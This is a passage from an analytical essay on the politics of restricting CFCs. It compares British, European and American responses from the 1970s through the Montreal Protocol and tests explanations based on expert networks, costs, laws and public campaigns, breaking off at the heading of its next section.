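But the critics are right about the substance. When ministers agreed on the target, sales had been falling by about 13,500 tonnes a year, and they needed to fall by only another 12,700 tonnes in two years. After the decision, the decline slowed to about 10,000 tonnes a year. The target might have mattered more to individual countries, since each one had to make the full cut. Denmark had nearly halved its use by 1979, according to the United Nations Environment Programme's *A Review of Government Responses to Governing Council Decision 8/7B and 9/13B* (1982), while Britain had cut its use by only about 30 percent when it replied to the programme.

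The capacity freeze was even looser. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the consolidation of precautionary measures* (1981) put capacity at 480,000 tonnes a year. Companies produced about 300,000 tonnes in 1981, so they could have raised output by 60 percent without breaking the rule. Sales for foam plastics rose by 52 percent between 1976 and 1981, and total sales, including exports, fell by only 9 percent.

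European shoppers had not turned against spray cans as Americans had. Factories in the Community filled 1,873 million cans in 1976 and 1,837 million in 1978, a fall of 2 percent, and British output of cans rose every year from 1975 to 1978. These figures include exports, so they are only a rough guide to what people bought. Sales of CFCs for sprays fell by 15 percent between 1976 and 1978, much more than the number of cans, which suggests that much of the reduction came from manufacturers changing the gas. Shoppers may also have contributed, because output of personal products, which used the most CFC, fell by about 9 percent.

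### What the British government concluded

Denis Howell, the junior environment minister, set out the British position in a Commons debate in July 1975. Joyce Butler, an MP from his own party, asked for a timetable to remove CFCs from sprays and said she was phasing out her own hair spray. Howell replied that a ban was premature and that there was "no need for panic action" (Hansard, 1975). Britain's atomic energy laboratory at Harwell had just advised him that CFCs might destroy ozone and that scientists should study the matter further.

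When the American Academy reported in 1976, Howell told Parliament that its conclusions agreed closely with his own. He said the Academy wanted further research before anyone decided whether to regulate (Hansard, 1976). This was accurate but left out the Academy's two-year limit. In March 1977 he still thought the evidence "would not justify any immediate action" (Hansard, 1977).

By 1979 American and British scientists were predicting similar ozone losses. The American Academy expected an eventual loss of 16.5 percent, and three British models gave 11, 13 and 16 percent. The European Commission's *Legal provisions of COM(1980)339* (1980) concluded that the real disagreement was about how far to trust such calculations. American scientists thought one-dimensional models were good enough because they reproduced the natural atmosphere fairly well. The British thought the atmosphere was too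 complicated for such models. Changing one poorly known value, the rate at which air mixes vertically, could shift the Harwell model's result to anywhere from 6 to 22 percent.

The two sides also disagreed about whether measurements could soon settle the matter. By American estimates, CFCs had already reduced ozone by about 2 percent, but nobody could detect a loss smaller than 5 percent. British and French scientists put the loss so far at 0.7 to 1.3 percent and thought they could detect 2 percent. If they were right, a few more years of observation would test the theory, which made waiting more reasonable.

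The British also calculated that stopping all emissions in 1983 instead of 1979 would raise the peak ozone loss only from 0.5 to 0.6 percent. The Academy's 1976 figures imply a larger increase, perhaps 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points. The Commission used the British result to argue that a five-year delay was acceptable, but admitted that five years would not be enough to fix the models. DuPont's argument for waiting had the same weakness.

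### Jobs, exports and ICI

Ministers were open about their commercial concerns. Howell told the Commons that banning aerosols would mean "a considerable loss to our balance of payments". Another MP replied that British exports would suffer anyway if other countries banned CFC sprays and British companies had no alternative to sell.

European CFC producers depended more on sprays than American producers did. In 1976 sprays took 72 percent of the CFC-11 and CFC-12 sold in the Community, and producers exported about a quarter of what they sold. They also had far more capacity than they needed. The Commission warned in 1980 that cutting CFC use in sprays by much more than 30 percent would probably cause social and economic problems for them, which helps explain why the target was so low.

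Governments often cited the jobs connected with CFCs, about 50,000 in Britain, and the 20,000 in aerosols in France. But most of these jobs would have survived a ban, because factories could fill cans with other gases. A Dutch study estimated that banning the existing propellants within about 18 months would eliminate 725 to 950 jobs in the Netherlands. With four years' notice and a satisfactory new fluorocarbon, 200 to 400 would be lost. Britain had about four times as many people, so a similar ban there might have eliminated 3,000 or 4,000 jobs, though British industry could have been more vulnerable.

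The influence of ICI (Imperial Chemical Industries), the leading British producer, on the government is harder to judge. *Green Consciousness or Dollar Diplomacy?*, a 1993 article by James Maxwell and Sanford Weiner, examines British policy, and Falkner lists it among the works that document corporate lobbying from the start of the controversy. Ministers consulted the industry and repeated some of its arguments. But British scientists had their own reasons to doubt the models, and a government with no CFC industry could have shared those doubts. ICI's interests probably made ministers more willing to accept the doubts and slower to ask what would happen if the models were right.

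### The British campaign of the late 1980s

British policy changed after the Antarctic ozone hole was discovered in 1985 and American campaigners, then British ones, took up the issue. According to the American negotiator Richard Benedick, quoted in *Transnational Policy Networks and the Role of Advocacy Scientists* (Grundmann, 2002), activists who went to Britain were giving television interviews and prompting press articles and questions in Parliament by early 1987. In April the British government asked the US State Department to restrain them.

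Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, then ran a consumer campaign against CFC sprays. By June 1988 the British aerosol industry had promised to end non-essential uses of CFCs by the end of 1989. The government welcomed the promise but did not support a ban, because it preferred to limit the total supply of CFCs (Hansard, 1988). In January 1989 the environment secretary, Nicholas Ridley, said that sprays accounted for 60 percent of British CFC use, and that the industry's phase-out alone would therefore meet the country's obligations under the Montreal Protocol (Hansard, 1989).

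The industry kept its promise. About 70 percent of British aerosols contained CFCs in 1975, but fewer than 10 percent did by the end of 1989, according to *Food Packaging and the Environment* (Walker, 1990). Walker worked for Friends of the Earth and credits its campaign, but the figure matches what ministers had forecast in May 1989. Most of the remaining products were medical or industrial. The government never passed a law, and a minister said in June 1989 that the industry's progress made one unnecessary (Hansard, 1989).

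The campaign is probably much of the reason the change came so quickly. The Montreal Protocol would have made CFCs scarcer in any case, but it allowed about another ten years to halve production. Julia Hailes, who also campaigned against CFC sprays, recalls in *TV clips CFCs and the ozone layer* (2020) that ICI executives were "very hostile" when she spoke to them. As in the United States, the companies that filled the cans had less reason to resist than CFC producers like ICI.

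A 2016 New Statesman article gives a different explanation, that scientists persuaded the prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, who had studied chemistry. This may help explain the government's new attitude to international controls. In March 1989 Britain and the other Community members agreed to end CFC production and use by 2000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *W. Europeans to Ban Gases Destroying Ozone Layer*. But Thatcher's 1989 speech to the United Nations, which the New Statesman article praises, cannot explain the aerosol industry's promise, because the industry had already made it.

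### Which explanation fits best?

The British reversal shows that shoppers could change an industry even when ministers would not. But by 1988 scientists had observed a huge ozone loss and American companies had been selling sprays without CFCs for a decade, so the same pressure might not have worked in 1976.

Weak public pressure is consistent with British policy in the 1970s. Gill attributes the weak pressure partly to Europeans' preoccupation with acid rain, chemical spills and the Chernobyl disaster, but Chernobyl happened in 1986, too late to explain the earlier decisions. A better explanation is that Europe had no scientist who campaigned as Rowland did. In Britain, James Lovelock, who had first measured CFCs in the air, opposed early controls. He told Grundmann, in *The role of expertise in governance processes*, that Rowland "went to every little town" to give his speech, and that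 the public and politicians would probably never have taken the issue seriously if he hadn't.

The way Europe organised its research seems less important. Gill points out that it had no equivalent of NASA and relied heavily on American work. But British groups had their own models and got similar results, so Britain had the information it needed.

A 1974 law gave British ministers the power to restrict CFC sprays, but they preferred their usual approach of negotiating with trade associations. Swiss officials had no such power, so they had to rely on voluntary cuts while parliament considered a new law.

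Membership of the Community probably slowed some countries down. The United States, Sweden, Canada and Norway were all outside it. Under Community law, the 1980 decision needed every member government's agreement, so the most reluctant ones could limit how far it went. Denmark, like Sweden and Norway, had no CFC producers, but it belonged to the Community and banned the sprays later than they did. Membership did not make a ban impossible, since Denmark was still a member when it imposed one.

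Most of the cases in the table fit producers' interests, but the United States had the world's largest CFC industry and banned the sprays anyway. Perhaps a government needed public pressure to act against a large CFC industry, but could act without that pressure if its country had no such industry. Sweden and Norway are the best test of this idea.

There is little evidence of what Swedish and Norwegian shoppers did before their governments acted. According to a later motion in the Swedish parliament, the 1979 ban roughly halved the country's CFC use. Sprays must therefore have made up about half of that use when the ban came, so Swedes had not stopped buying them. They may still have cut back considerably, as Americans had, or put pressure on politicians in other ways.

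Comparing about a dozen countries can rule out simple claims, but it cannot measure how much each of at least five possible causes mattered. The countries also influenced one another, and most of the Community's members made a single joint decision. The comparison does show that the science alone was not enough to produce a ban and that a country with a large CFC industry could still adopt one. The evidence on whether a government could ban the sprays without public pressure comes largely from Sweden and Norway, and sales figures or newspapers from those countries between 1974 and 1978 would be the best place to look for an answer.

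## What happened after the ban, when public attention had faded?

For several years after the 1978 ban, few people other than scientists, officials, lobbyists and a few environmental lawyers paid attention to CFCs. This was the closest the case came to expert-led governance, in which specialists restrict a hazard with little or no public pressure. By early 1985, governments had agreed on a treaty that set no limits, and world CFC production was growing again. In 1987, two years after British scientists reported an ozone hole over Antarctica, governments agreed to halve production.

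### The plan that lapsed

The ban did not cover refrigeration, air conditioning, foams or solvents. In about 1980, the magazine Resources considered whether the spray-can dispute of "a few years ago" had been environmental alarmism and concluded that the danger was real. It expected American CFC use to decline, partly because of tighter government rules.

In October 1980 the EPA gave notice that it was considering a rule to cap total American CFC production, possibly with permits that companies could trade. Ronald Reagan won the presidency the next month, and the officials he appointed let the plan lapse.

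In a talk after the Montreal Protocol, Daniel Albritton, an atmospheric scientist at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, said that CFC emissions had risen quickly until 1974, then levelled off and fallen slightly until about 1983. For a while, he said, it looked as if the problem might go away on its own, but then world production began to grow again by several percent a year.

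### Why the predicted loss rose and then fell

The National Academy of Sciences kept revising its forecast of how much ozone would eventually disappear if emissions stayed constant.

| Academy report | Predicted ozone loss | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | About 7% | |
| 1979 | About 16% | One reaction went much faster than chemists had thought |
| 1982 | 5 to 9% | New measurements implied less hydroxyl in the lower stratosphere |
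| 1983 | 2 to 4% | Probably further changes to reaction rates |

For 1979, Resources and Pielke both give a range of 11 to 16 percent, perhaps to include some models' lower results. Resources added that skin cancer rates might rise by 50 percent. The estimate more than doubled before it fell. Pielke describes a steady fall, but he starts from the mistaken figure of 15 to 18 percent for 1976.

The 1982 revision came mainly from laboratory work that lowered estimates of hydroxyl in the stratosphere. Hydroxyl breaks up hydrogen chloride, so with less of it, more of the chlorine stays in that harmless form. Modellers were also beginning to allow for rising methane and carbon dioxide, which offset some of the damage. Methane ties up loose chlorine, and carbon dioxide cools the upper stratosphere, which slows the reactions that destroy ozone.

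Opponents of further controls used the lower numbers. In March 1984, the Christian Science Monitor suggested, in a passage Pielke quotes, that the United States had "acted more out of fear than foresight" in banning the chemicals.

But the low estimates applied only if emissions stayed constant, and by 1984 emissions were rising. According to Albritton, later models showed an ozone loss of about 10 percent in less than 75 years if emissions grew by 3 percent a year. At that rate, emissions would be nine times as high after 75 years. If governments froze emissions instead, the average loss over the same period would be no more than about 2 percent. The industry's growth rate therefore mattered at least as much as the reaction rates that chemists kept correcting.

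### A lawsuit and a treaty without limits

American campaigners could still act without much public attention by relying on the ozone provision in the 1977 Clean Air Act amendments. Pielke credits the provision's wording largely to Radford Byerly, who worked for the House Science Committee. In 1984 the NRDC, which had petitioned for the original ban, sued the EPA for failing to follow up its 1980 plan. In a settlement, the EPA accepted 1987 deadlines for deciding whether to regulate further.

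A few lawyers did this without a mass campaign behind them. But they relied on a law that Congress had passed in 1977, soon after spray cans had been a national issue. Public attention in the 1970s may therefore have helped the lawyers years after most people had lost interest.

On 22 March 1985, governments signed the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, promising to cooperate on research and share information, but they could not agree on limits for CFCs. Each side proposed a policy that would require it to change almost nothing. The United States and other countries that had restricted CFC sprays wanted everyone to do the same, while the European Community preferred a cap on production capacity, which it already had.

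Pielke counts the convention as meaningful action under scientific uncertainty. It gave governments a useful framework for negotiating a later protocol, but it did not require any company to make less CFC.

### The ozone hole

In May 1985, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey published ozone measurements from Halley Bay, Antarctica. Ozone there in early spring was about 40 percent lower than in the 1960s. Benedick (2005), in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, recalls that the group had hesitated to publish because the losses seemed too large to believe. Satellite software had treated such low readings over the same region as probable errors.

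The models had not predicted the hole because they included only reactions between gases, and the crucial reactions happen on cloud particles. In winter a ring of strong winds, the polar vortex, traps air over Antarctica, and the air gets cold enough for clouds to form in the stratosphere. On the cloud particles, hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate, which normally keep chlorine harmless, react and release it in forms that sunlight can split. When the sun returns in spring, the chlorine destroys ozone until the air warms and the vortex breaks up. These were the kind of unrecognised reactions that the Academy's panel had warned about in 1976.

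Benedick writes that chlorine over Antarctica had tripled from its natural level of 0.6 parts per billion with no visible effect on ozone, and that ozone collapsed once chlorine passed 2 parts per billion. Anyone who had looked only at ozone would have had little warning.

Benedick also says that the British government, which still opposed strong controls, stopped paying for the Antarctic research in 1985, a decision he blames on politics. He says the American chemical manufacturers' association paid for it instead because its members hoped to avoid controls but wanted to settle the question either way.

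### What the negotiators knew

Formal negotiations on CFC limits began in late 1986. By then the ozone hole was well known, but scientists disagreed about its cause. Some suspected CFCs, and others thought changes in the winds or the solar cycle might explain it. Benedick writes that most scientists considered the hole an anomaly because it did not fit the models.

Albritton says scientists did not offer the ozone hole as a reason for the treaty because they had no consensus about it. According to Pielke, even when the EPA proposed rules to carry out the treaty, it wrote that it had "de facto assumed" the hole was unrelated to CFCs. This may have been a working assumption for the agency's calculations more than a judgement about the cause. An international expedition was in Antarctica while the negotiators were finishing the treaty. Its first results came out about two weeks after the signing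 and showed high levels of chlorine and the worst seasonal ozone loss so far.

Scientists also disputed measurements from the rest of the world. Ground stations showed total ozone falling by about 4 percent in the 1980s, after a rise in the 1960s and little change in the 1970s. Above 30 kilometres, one set of ground instruments showed a decline of about 7.5 percent, and a satellite showed about 13 percent at high latitudes. Some scientists thought these declines broadly matched the theory. Others pointed out that dust from the 1982 eruption of El Chichón in Mexico could have distorted the ground readings, that the satellite's sensors drifted, and that six or seven years were too few to establish a trend.

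So the scientific case for the treaty rested mostly on models, as the case for the 1978 ban had, but it was better organised. In 1984 American agencies, two United Nations bodies, the European Commission and others started a joint assessment. About 150 scientists from several countries worked on it by Benedick's count, or about 200 by Albritton's, and they produced nearly 1,100 pages in 1986. Albritton thought policymakers trusted the assessment because it was authoritative, international and comprehensive. European governments could no longer dismiss the results as the work of American modellers alone.

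The scientists compared what would happen if emissions kept growing, grew half as fast or stayed at the current level. A freeze looked adequate for the world as a whole, but the models predicted very different losses in different places:

| Place | Predicted ozone loss within 75 years under a freeze |
|---|---|
| Equator | Less than 1% |
| 40° north (roughly New York or Madrid) | 4% |
| 60° north (roughly Oslo or Helsinki) | Up to 7% |

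Albritton thought this was perhaps the most telling point scientists presented. Many of the negotiating countries were among those with the most to lose. A freeze could also let ozone in the upper stratosphere fall by as much as 25 percent, which would cool the air there by about 5°C and might change its circulation.

The scientists concluded that keeping these effects within "acceptable limits" would require a substantial cut. The limits they had in mind were ozone losses no larger than natural variation, and surface warming less than a quarter of what they expected from carbon dioxide. This was a judgement about how much change people should accept, and they stated it openly, but chemistry alone could not show that it was right.

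The hole could still have influenced governments without appearing in the formal case. Benedick calls it alarming, and Hammitt writes in *The Successful International Response to Stratospheric Ozone Depletion* (2009) that industrialised countries took the lead "particularly after" its discovery. The discovery probably made officials more willing to believe that the models might be underestimating the danger.

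### The dispute in Washington

In the spring of 1987, some members of the Reagan administration tried to weaken the American position and, according to Benedick, to remove him as chief negotiator. They played down the science and suggested that people could protect themselves with hats and sunglasses. Congress, scientists, the press and the public ridiculed the idea.

The opponents also lost the economic argument. The president's Council of Economic Advisers found that preventing deaths from skin cancer would be worth far more than the controls would cost. The EPA later reached a similar conclusion about its rules for carrying out the treaty, according to Hammitt.

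On 5 June 1987 the Senate voted 80 to 2 for a resolution urging Reagan to seek a strong treaty. Senators had voted down a ban on CFC sprays in 1976, but the two votes are not quite comparable because the 1987 resolution was not binding. Senators in 1987 also faced much less resistance from business, because DuPont and the industry's main lobby had accepted international limits the year before. Benedick says that American industry stayed out of the campaign against the treaty.

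Reagan then personally confirmed the American position. Benedick attributes this partly to the public ridicule, but the president also had a favourable economic study, a nearly unanimous Senate and little opposition from industry. It is hard to tell which of these mattered most to him.

### From half to zero

On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol. It froze CFC consumption at the 1986 level, then required a cut of 20 percent by about 1994 and 50 percent by about 1999. It also covered halons, bromine compounds used in fire extinguishers.

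These cuts were smaller than they sound. Albritton expected some countries to stay out, so the 20 percent cut might only keep world emissions roughly level. Europe could also meet its share fairly cheaply because, as Hammitt points out, its companies were still filling sprays with CFCs in 1986 and could give up this easy use first. American companies had already given it up and had to start with harder ones.

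The negotiators had planned to review the treaty in 1990, and new evidence soon made it look too weak. In March 1988, days before DuPont announced its phase-out, the Ozone Trends Panel reported that it had re-examined ground and satellite measurements and found larger ozone losses than the models behind the treaty had predicted. Benedick writes that chlorine had reached about 3 parts per billion and would have to fall to 2 before the Antarctic hole could heal, so holding it steady would have made the hole permanent.

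Governments therefore moved from a 50 percent cut to a complete phase-out. The United States and the European Union ended almost all CFC production and imports by 1996, and later changes to the treaty raised the number of controlled chemicals from eight to more than 90.

Benedick says the phase-out cost much less than people had predicted. Hammitt says American costs were about what the EPA had estimated. Both could be right if Benedick had the industry's forecasts in mind. The United States kept administrative costs low by issuing tradable permits for making and importing CFCs. The permits needed four officials and cost companies $2.4 million a year in paperwork. The EPA had estimated that separate rules for each use would need 32 officials and cost companies $300 million a year.

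### Was public concern unnecessary?

Pielke argues in *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg* that the ozone case shows how much governments can do without intense public concern. He cites the official United Nations history's count of newspaper stories about ozone depletion between 1977 and 1985, and an American poll from the winter after the signing.

The count covers leading newspapers in the United States, Britain, China and the Soviet Union. The New York Times ran about 20 stories in 1982. In every other year, ten leading newspapers together published fewer than that. Judging by newspaper coverage, public attention does seem to have faded.

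But the count starts after the heavy coverage of 1974 to 1976 and after American agencies had announced the phase-out of CFC sprays, and it ends in the year the ozone hole was discovered. In between, the United States finished a ban it had already announced, the European Community adopted its modest cut, and governments signed a convention that set no limits. The low numbers therefore fit a stall in regulation better than they fit the idea that governments could make major progress unnoticed. They also don't measure public attention in 1986 and 1987, when governments negotiated the first worldwide limits.

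In a poll from December 1987 and January 1988, Americans ranked ozone depletion 14th of 28 environmental problems. Fewer than half expressed "serious concern" about it, and respondents worried more about farm runoff and contaminated tap water. Pielke notes that the United States signed the Montreal Protocol several months before the poll and ratified it a few months after.

The poll's timing makes it weaker evidence about why the government signed. Some people may have worried less because they had just heard that world leaders had dealt with the problem. The poll is more relevant to ratification, which the Senate approved unanimously in March 1988. But by then the government and the main industry lobby both supported the treaty, so senators hardly needed public pressure to vote for it.

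The ranking is also weak evidence of how many people cared. A problem can come 14th on a list and still worry tens of millions of Americans, and politicians may act on that worry if hardly anyone objects. Pielke cites a review by Paul Burstein, who found that public opinion influenced Congress much more when people opposed a measure than when they supported it. This suggests that the lack of opposition may have mattered more than the strength of support. Few Americans had a reason to oppose the treaty, since most of its costs would reach them only through the prices of products like refrigerators and air conditioners.

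Pielke's argument also leaves out the effect of earlier public concern. Concern may have been modest during the 1987 negotiations, but shoppers had given up sprays in the 1970s and a ban had followed. These changes left American CFC producers with less to lose from limits on sprays abroad and more reason to want their European competitors under the same rules.

Good evidence supports a narrower version of Pielke's claim, that governments can restrict a hazard that is nowhere near the top of the public's list of concerns. Outside a few rich countries, most people had not heard of the problem or did not care. An Indian diplomat told Benedick it was a "rich man's problem". Benedick adds that environmental groups generally avoided apocalyptic language and that he told his delegation never to exaggerate the science.

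It is much less clear that the same treaty would have followed if the public had paid as little attention as it did in 1982. The NRDC's lawsuit and the international assessment both began in 1984, before anyone had reported the ozone hole, so the United States would probably have reconsidered its rules anyway. But the discovery of the hole, renewed growth in production, the court deadlines and DuPont's change of position all came within about three years, so nobody can measure how much the public's renewed interest added. Without it, the result might have been a freeze, or the same treaty several years later.

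### The ozone layer today

Countries have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the United Nations Ozone Secretariat. Recovery is slow because the gases last so long. Atmospheric chemists quoted by Pielke estimated that chlorine and bromine are leaving the stratosphere three to four times more slowly than they built up. Since about 2000, chlorine and bromine levels over Antarctica have fallen about a third of the way back to where they were before the ozone hole appeared.

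In the 2022 United Nations assessment, scientists expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by around 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over Antarctica, if current policies continue (World Meteorological Organization, *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*). The executive summary of the next assessment has been published, and the full report is due at the end of 2026 (NOAA, *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion*, 2026).

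The size of the hole still varies greatly with the weather, so one year's hole is a poor guide to whether the treaty is working. WMO (2026) reported that the 2025 hole was among the five weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. Its area averaged about 9.6 million square miles (25 million square kilometres) at the height of the season. NOAA (2026) attributed its size to an unusually strong polar vortex. With chlorine and bromine at their 2000 peak, the same weather would have produced a hole 1 to 2 million square miles larger.

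A loophole in the treaty may be more of a concern. It lets companies keep making ozone-depleting substances as feedstocks, the raw materials for other chemicals. Governments allowed this because they assumed that only 0.5 percent would leak and that production would decline. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) report much higher emissions than those assumptions implied. These emissions and debris from spacecraft could together delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade, according to research described in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026).

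## Did a network of experts bring about the restrictions?

The restrictions on CFCs could not have happened without experts, because nobody else could have discovered the danger. But expert advice was not enough, since governments with much the same evidence acted very differently. The political scientist Peter Haas made the best-known argument for expert influence in 1992, writing that a network of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials shaped the rules. His argument fits the Montreal Protocol much better than the American ban on CFC sprays.

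A simpler account is still popular. *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* (2025) says that policymakers "listened to science and acted at a global level", with help from citizens and company leaders. Pielke objects that American policymakers decided to act before scientists agreed, and that the science then became more uncertain.

### Haas's argument

Haas called this kind of network an epistemic community. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, listed four things that its members share:

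- **Values** that give them a reason to act. In the ozone case, one might be that people should not risk the health of later generations for the sake of hair spray.
- **Causal beliefs** about what produces the problem, such as the belief that chlorine from CFCs destroys ozone.
- **Tests of validity**, meaning agreed ways of judging whether a claim is true, such as checking a model against balloon measurements.
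- **A policy aim**, such as limiting CFC production.

Members can come from different professions, but they must share all four. Chemists who agree about chlorine's effect on ozone but disagree about what governments should do would not qualify.

Haas thought officials turn to such experts when a problem is so unfamiliar that they don't know what their own country's interests are. Often they ask only after a shock or crisis. The experts can then explain the causes, predict the effects of different policies and rule some out. If they also get government jobs, their influence can outlast the crisis. Haas did not think experts override politics. He noted that officials sometimes consult them to justify a decision they have already made, or to have someone to blame if it goes wrong.

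He applied the idea to ozone in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992). He argued that members of the community collected information, passed it to governments and manufacturers, and helped both work out their policies. They persuaded individuals and also took control of some of the channels through which governments made decisions. Most importantly, they influenced the United States and DuPont, which changed the situation for everyone else. A British minister who still doubted the models in 1987 had to deal with an American government that wanted a treaty and a leading CFC producer that accepted limits.

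UCLouvain's *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer* names 14 people whom Haas counted as members. Nine were scientists: Rowland, Molina, Ralph Cicerone, Richard Stolarski, Michael McElroy, Steve Wofsy of Harvard, Robert Watson of NASA, Paul Crutzen of the Max Planck Institute for Chemistry, and Joseph Farman, who reported the ozone hole. The other five were officials: Mostafa Tolba and Peter Usher of the United Nations Environment Programme, EPA head Lee Thomas, and John Negroponte and Richard Benedick of the State Department.

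According to Dunlop's *Epistemic Communities* (2011), Haas generally expects policymaking without a community of experts to follow "more conventional, unreflective paths". On CFCs, he credits the community with affecting when the rules came and how strict they were. This implies that governments would have acted later and less strictly without it, but not that they would never have acted.

### Does the argument cover the 1970s?

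Haas based his study on more than 35 interviews from 1988 to 1990 and on files from the State Department and the United Nations. Most of his notes concern events between 1985 and 1990. For the 1970s, he mainly cites the original scientific papers and published histories.

His list of members also reflects the later period. Thomas took over the EPA in January 1985, and Benedick became chief negotiator the same year. The list includes many of the scientists who gave the warning in the 1970s but none of the main officials who acted on it. It omits Russell Train, who ran the EPA when it announced the phase-out of CFC sprays, and names no one from the FDA, which regulated most of those sprays.

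The specialists of those years only partly fit the description of an epistemic community. By the end of 1976 most American specialists believed that CFCs deplete ozone, and they broadly agreed on how to test this, but they did not share a policy aim. Rowland told Congress that economic disruption deserved "minimal weight" compared with possible harm to the environment, while the National Academy's committee was willing to wait up to two years before deciding. Many of Rowland's colleagues considered him an extremist, according to Grundmann. British scientists distrusted the one-dimensional models that Americans relied on, so they did not accept the same tests of validity.

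Grundmann concludes that there was "strictly speaking, no epistemic community" until scientists began writing joint international assessments, the first in 1986. This seems right for an international community. A smaller American one might have existed earlier, made up of Rowland, a few other chemists and the officials on the federal task force who thought restrictions would be necessary. But that community would include only people who already wanted restrictions, so its existence cannot explain why they prevailed over experts who preferred to wait.

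The later period has a similar problem. Thomas and Benedick were making American policy, so if they count as members of the expert community, the community influenced that policy by definition. Supporting Haas's argument would require evidence that they held their views because scientists had persuaded them. His interviews are the right kind of evidence, but officials interviewed after a popular treaty had good reason to say they had followed the science.

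Dunlop found 638 works that cited Haas's introductory essay. Few checked whether the experts they discussed shared all four kinds of belief, and most used "epistemic community" loosely for any group of experts who advise governments.

Haas also expected that an epistemic community, unlike an interest group, would withdraw its advice or suspend judgement if the evidence changed. The early 1980s offer a partial test, because the Academy's forecast of ozone loss fell sharply. Some American officials seem to have followed the evidence. According to Sunstein, members of the American delegation to the ozone talks said in 1982 that they would not have banned the sprays if they had known in 1977 what they had since learned.

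But in 1983 the United States began to support international limits on CFC sprays, just as the forecast of ozone loss reached its lowest point. New evidence is therefore unlikely to explain the change. Sunstein links it to the arrival of William Ruckelshaus as head of the EPA and to the low cost of the limits for Americans, whose country had already banned these sprays.

### Framing and formal assessments

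The political scientist Karen Litfin thought agreement among experts explained only part of what happened. According to India Environment Portal's *Science backs the politically correct*, a review of her book, she paid more attention to how people framed and interpreted the evidence. In *Ozone discourses* (1994), Litfin gave an important role to "knowledge brokers", who translate research into terms policymakers can use.

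The record contains several choices of this kind. In the 1970s Cicerone told Congress that if the models were wrong by a factor of two, the problem could be half or twice as big as predicted. The industry cited the same uncertainty as a reason to wait. Assumptions about emissions growth also affected the projected harm. *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* mentions projections in which the damage to health was 90 percent greater if CFC emissions grew by 2.5 percent a year rather than 1.2 percent. By 1986 the EPA was also asking how much emissions would have to fall to stop chlorine from building up, a question that did not depend on the disputed details of how chlorine destroys ozone.

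Scientists had previously spoken of the ozone layer getting thinner. Grundmann credits Rowland with coining the word "hole" and thinks it made the danger sound much more dramatic.

It is hard to test how much these choices mattered, because after a policy succeeds one can nearly always find a framing that suited it. DuPont's change of position is perhaps the best evidence for Litfin's view, since the company drew opposite conclusions from scientific uncertainty at different times. But its commercial prospects had also changed, and Maxwell and Briscoe think that mattered more.

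Litfin also wrote, in a passage that Dialogue Earth quotes, that companies would not produce substitutes without regulation, and that many people would not consider regulation without the promise of substitutes. This describes refrigeration in the 1980s well, but not sprays in the 1970s, when hydrocarbons, pumps and roll-ons were already on sale.

Edward Parson, who wrote a history of the ozone negotiations, emphasised formal assessments, in which scientists jointly review the evidence for policymakers. In the early 1980s there were six competing reports on ozone, from NASA, the Academy, the European Community, the British government and two United Nations bodies. Watson told Grundmann that industry and others were looking at how the reports differed instead of what they had in common. So he worked to get the scientists to write a single international report, which appeared in 1986.

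A network of experts probably helped bring about the restrictions. Negotiators who disagreed about almost everything else could start from the same numbers. But some of the assessments that people credit came too late to influence the 1987 treaty. The Ozone Trends Panel reported in March 1988, and *Eliminating Chlorofluorocarbons* (2003), a chapter of Parson's history, covers major changes in scientific understanding that followed the treaty. These later findings can help explain why governments tightened the rules, but not why they first agreed to them.

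### Costs, laws and campaigners

Sunstein thinks the United States supported the treaty because it expected to gain far more than it would spend. He cites an EPA estimate from the time, in 1985 dollars:

| | Benefits to the US | Cost to the US | Ozone loss by 2050 | Ozone loss by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | None | None | 15.7% | 50% |
| Only the US follows the treaty's rules | $1,373 billion | $21 billion | 10.4% | 49% |
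| All parties follow them | $3,575 billion | $21 billion | 1.9% | 1.2% |

American action alone would have delayed the loss of ozone but made almost no difference to the ozone layer by 2100. The benefits of that delay would still have been about 65 times the cost, mostly because the EPA expected more than five million Americans to die of skin cancer by 2165 if nobody controlled CFCs.

These figures make the decision look easy, but the government needed experts to produce them. Chemists had to predict the ozone loss, medical researchers to estimate the cancers, and economists to put a value on the lives. Haas said experts influence governments partly by telling them what their interests are, so he and Sunstein may be describing the same process at different stages.

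The two explanations are easier to tell apart in the case of climate change. Scientists broadly agreed about the danger, but influential studies suggested that the 1997 Kyoto Protocol would cost the United States more than it gained, and the country refused to join. This suggests that expert agreement has much less effect when the expected costs are high. However, Grundmann attributes the refusal to weak American media attention, so the comparison does not settle which explanation is right.

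Pielke and Betsill (1997), in *Policy for science for policy*, give most of the credit to Congress. They were responding to a study that praised NASA's research managers for connecting science with policy. They argue that the ozone wording in the Clean Air Act, which legislators first proposed in 1975, mattered more. That wording required the EPA to act once it could reasonably expect harm, so research findings had legal consequences.

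The wording mattered when the Reagan administration lost interest. Two members of Congress tried to remove the requirement in 1981, but Senator Robert Stafford led a successful effort to keep it. In May 1983 the NRDC warned that it would sue. Some EPA officials wanted to withdraw the agency's 1980 plan for further limits, but several agency scientists objected to arguing that CFCs were harmless, a claim the EPA would have had to defend in court. Early in 1985 Thomas agreed to discuss a settlement. Farman's paper on the ozone hole did not appear until May, so the discovery cannot have been what first brought the EPA back to the issue.

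Pielke and Betsill compare this with acid rain. In 1980 Congress created a ten-year research programme to assess the options for policymakers. Its managers concentrated on basic science, published their first assessment two years late and finished the last one too late for the 1990 debate on the Clean Air Act, and nobody sued. Congress still passed acid rain controls that year, so lawmakers can evidently act without a working arrangement of this kind.

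Grundmann sees the dispute as a contest for public credibility between the industry lobby and a network of scientists, environmental groups and officials who openly argued for controls. Rowland and his allies gained credibility slowly, and the ozone hole then seemed to prove them right. In Grundmann's view, the hole mattered much more than the official assessments because it alarmed the public, which put pressure on politicians and companies.

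### Checking the explanations against three episodes

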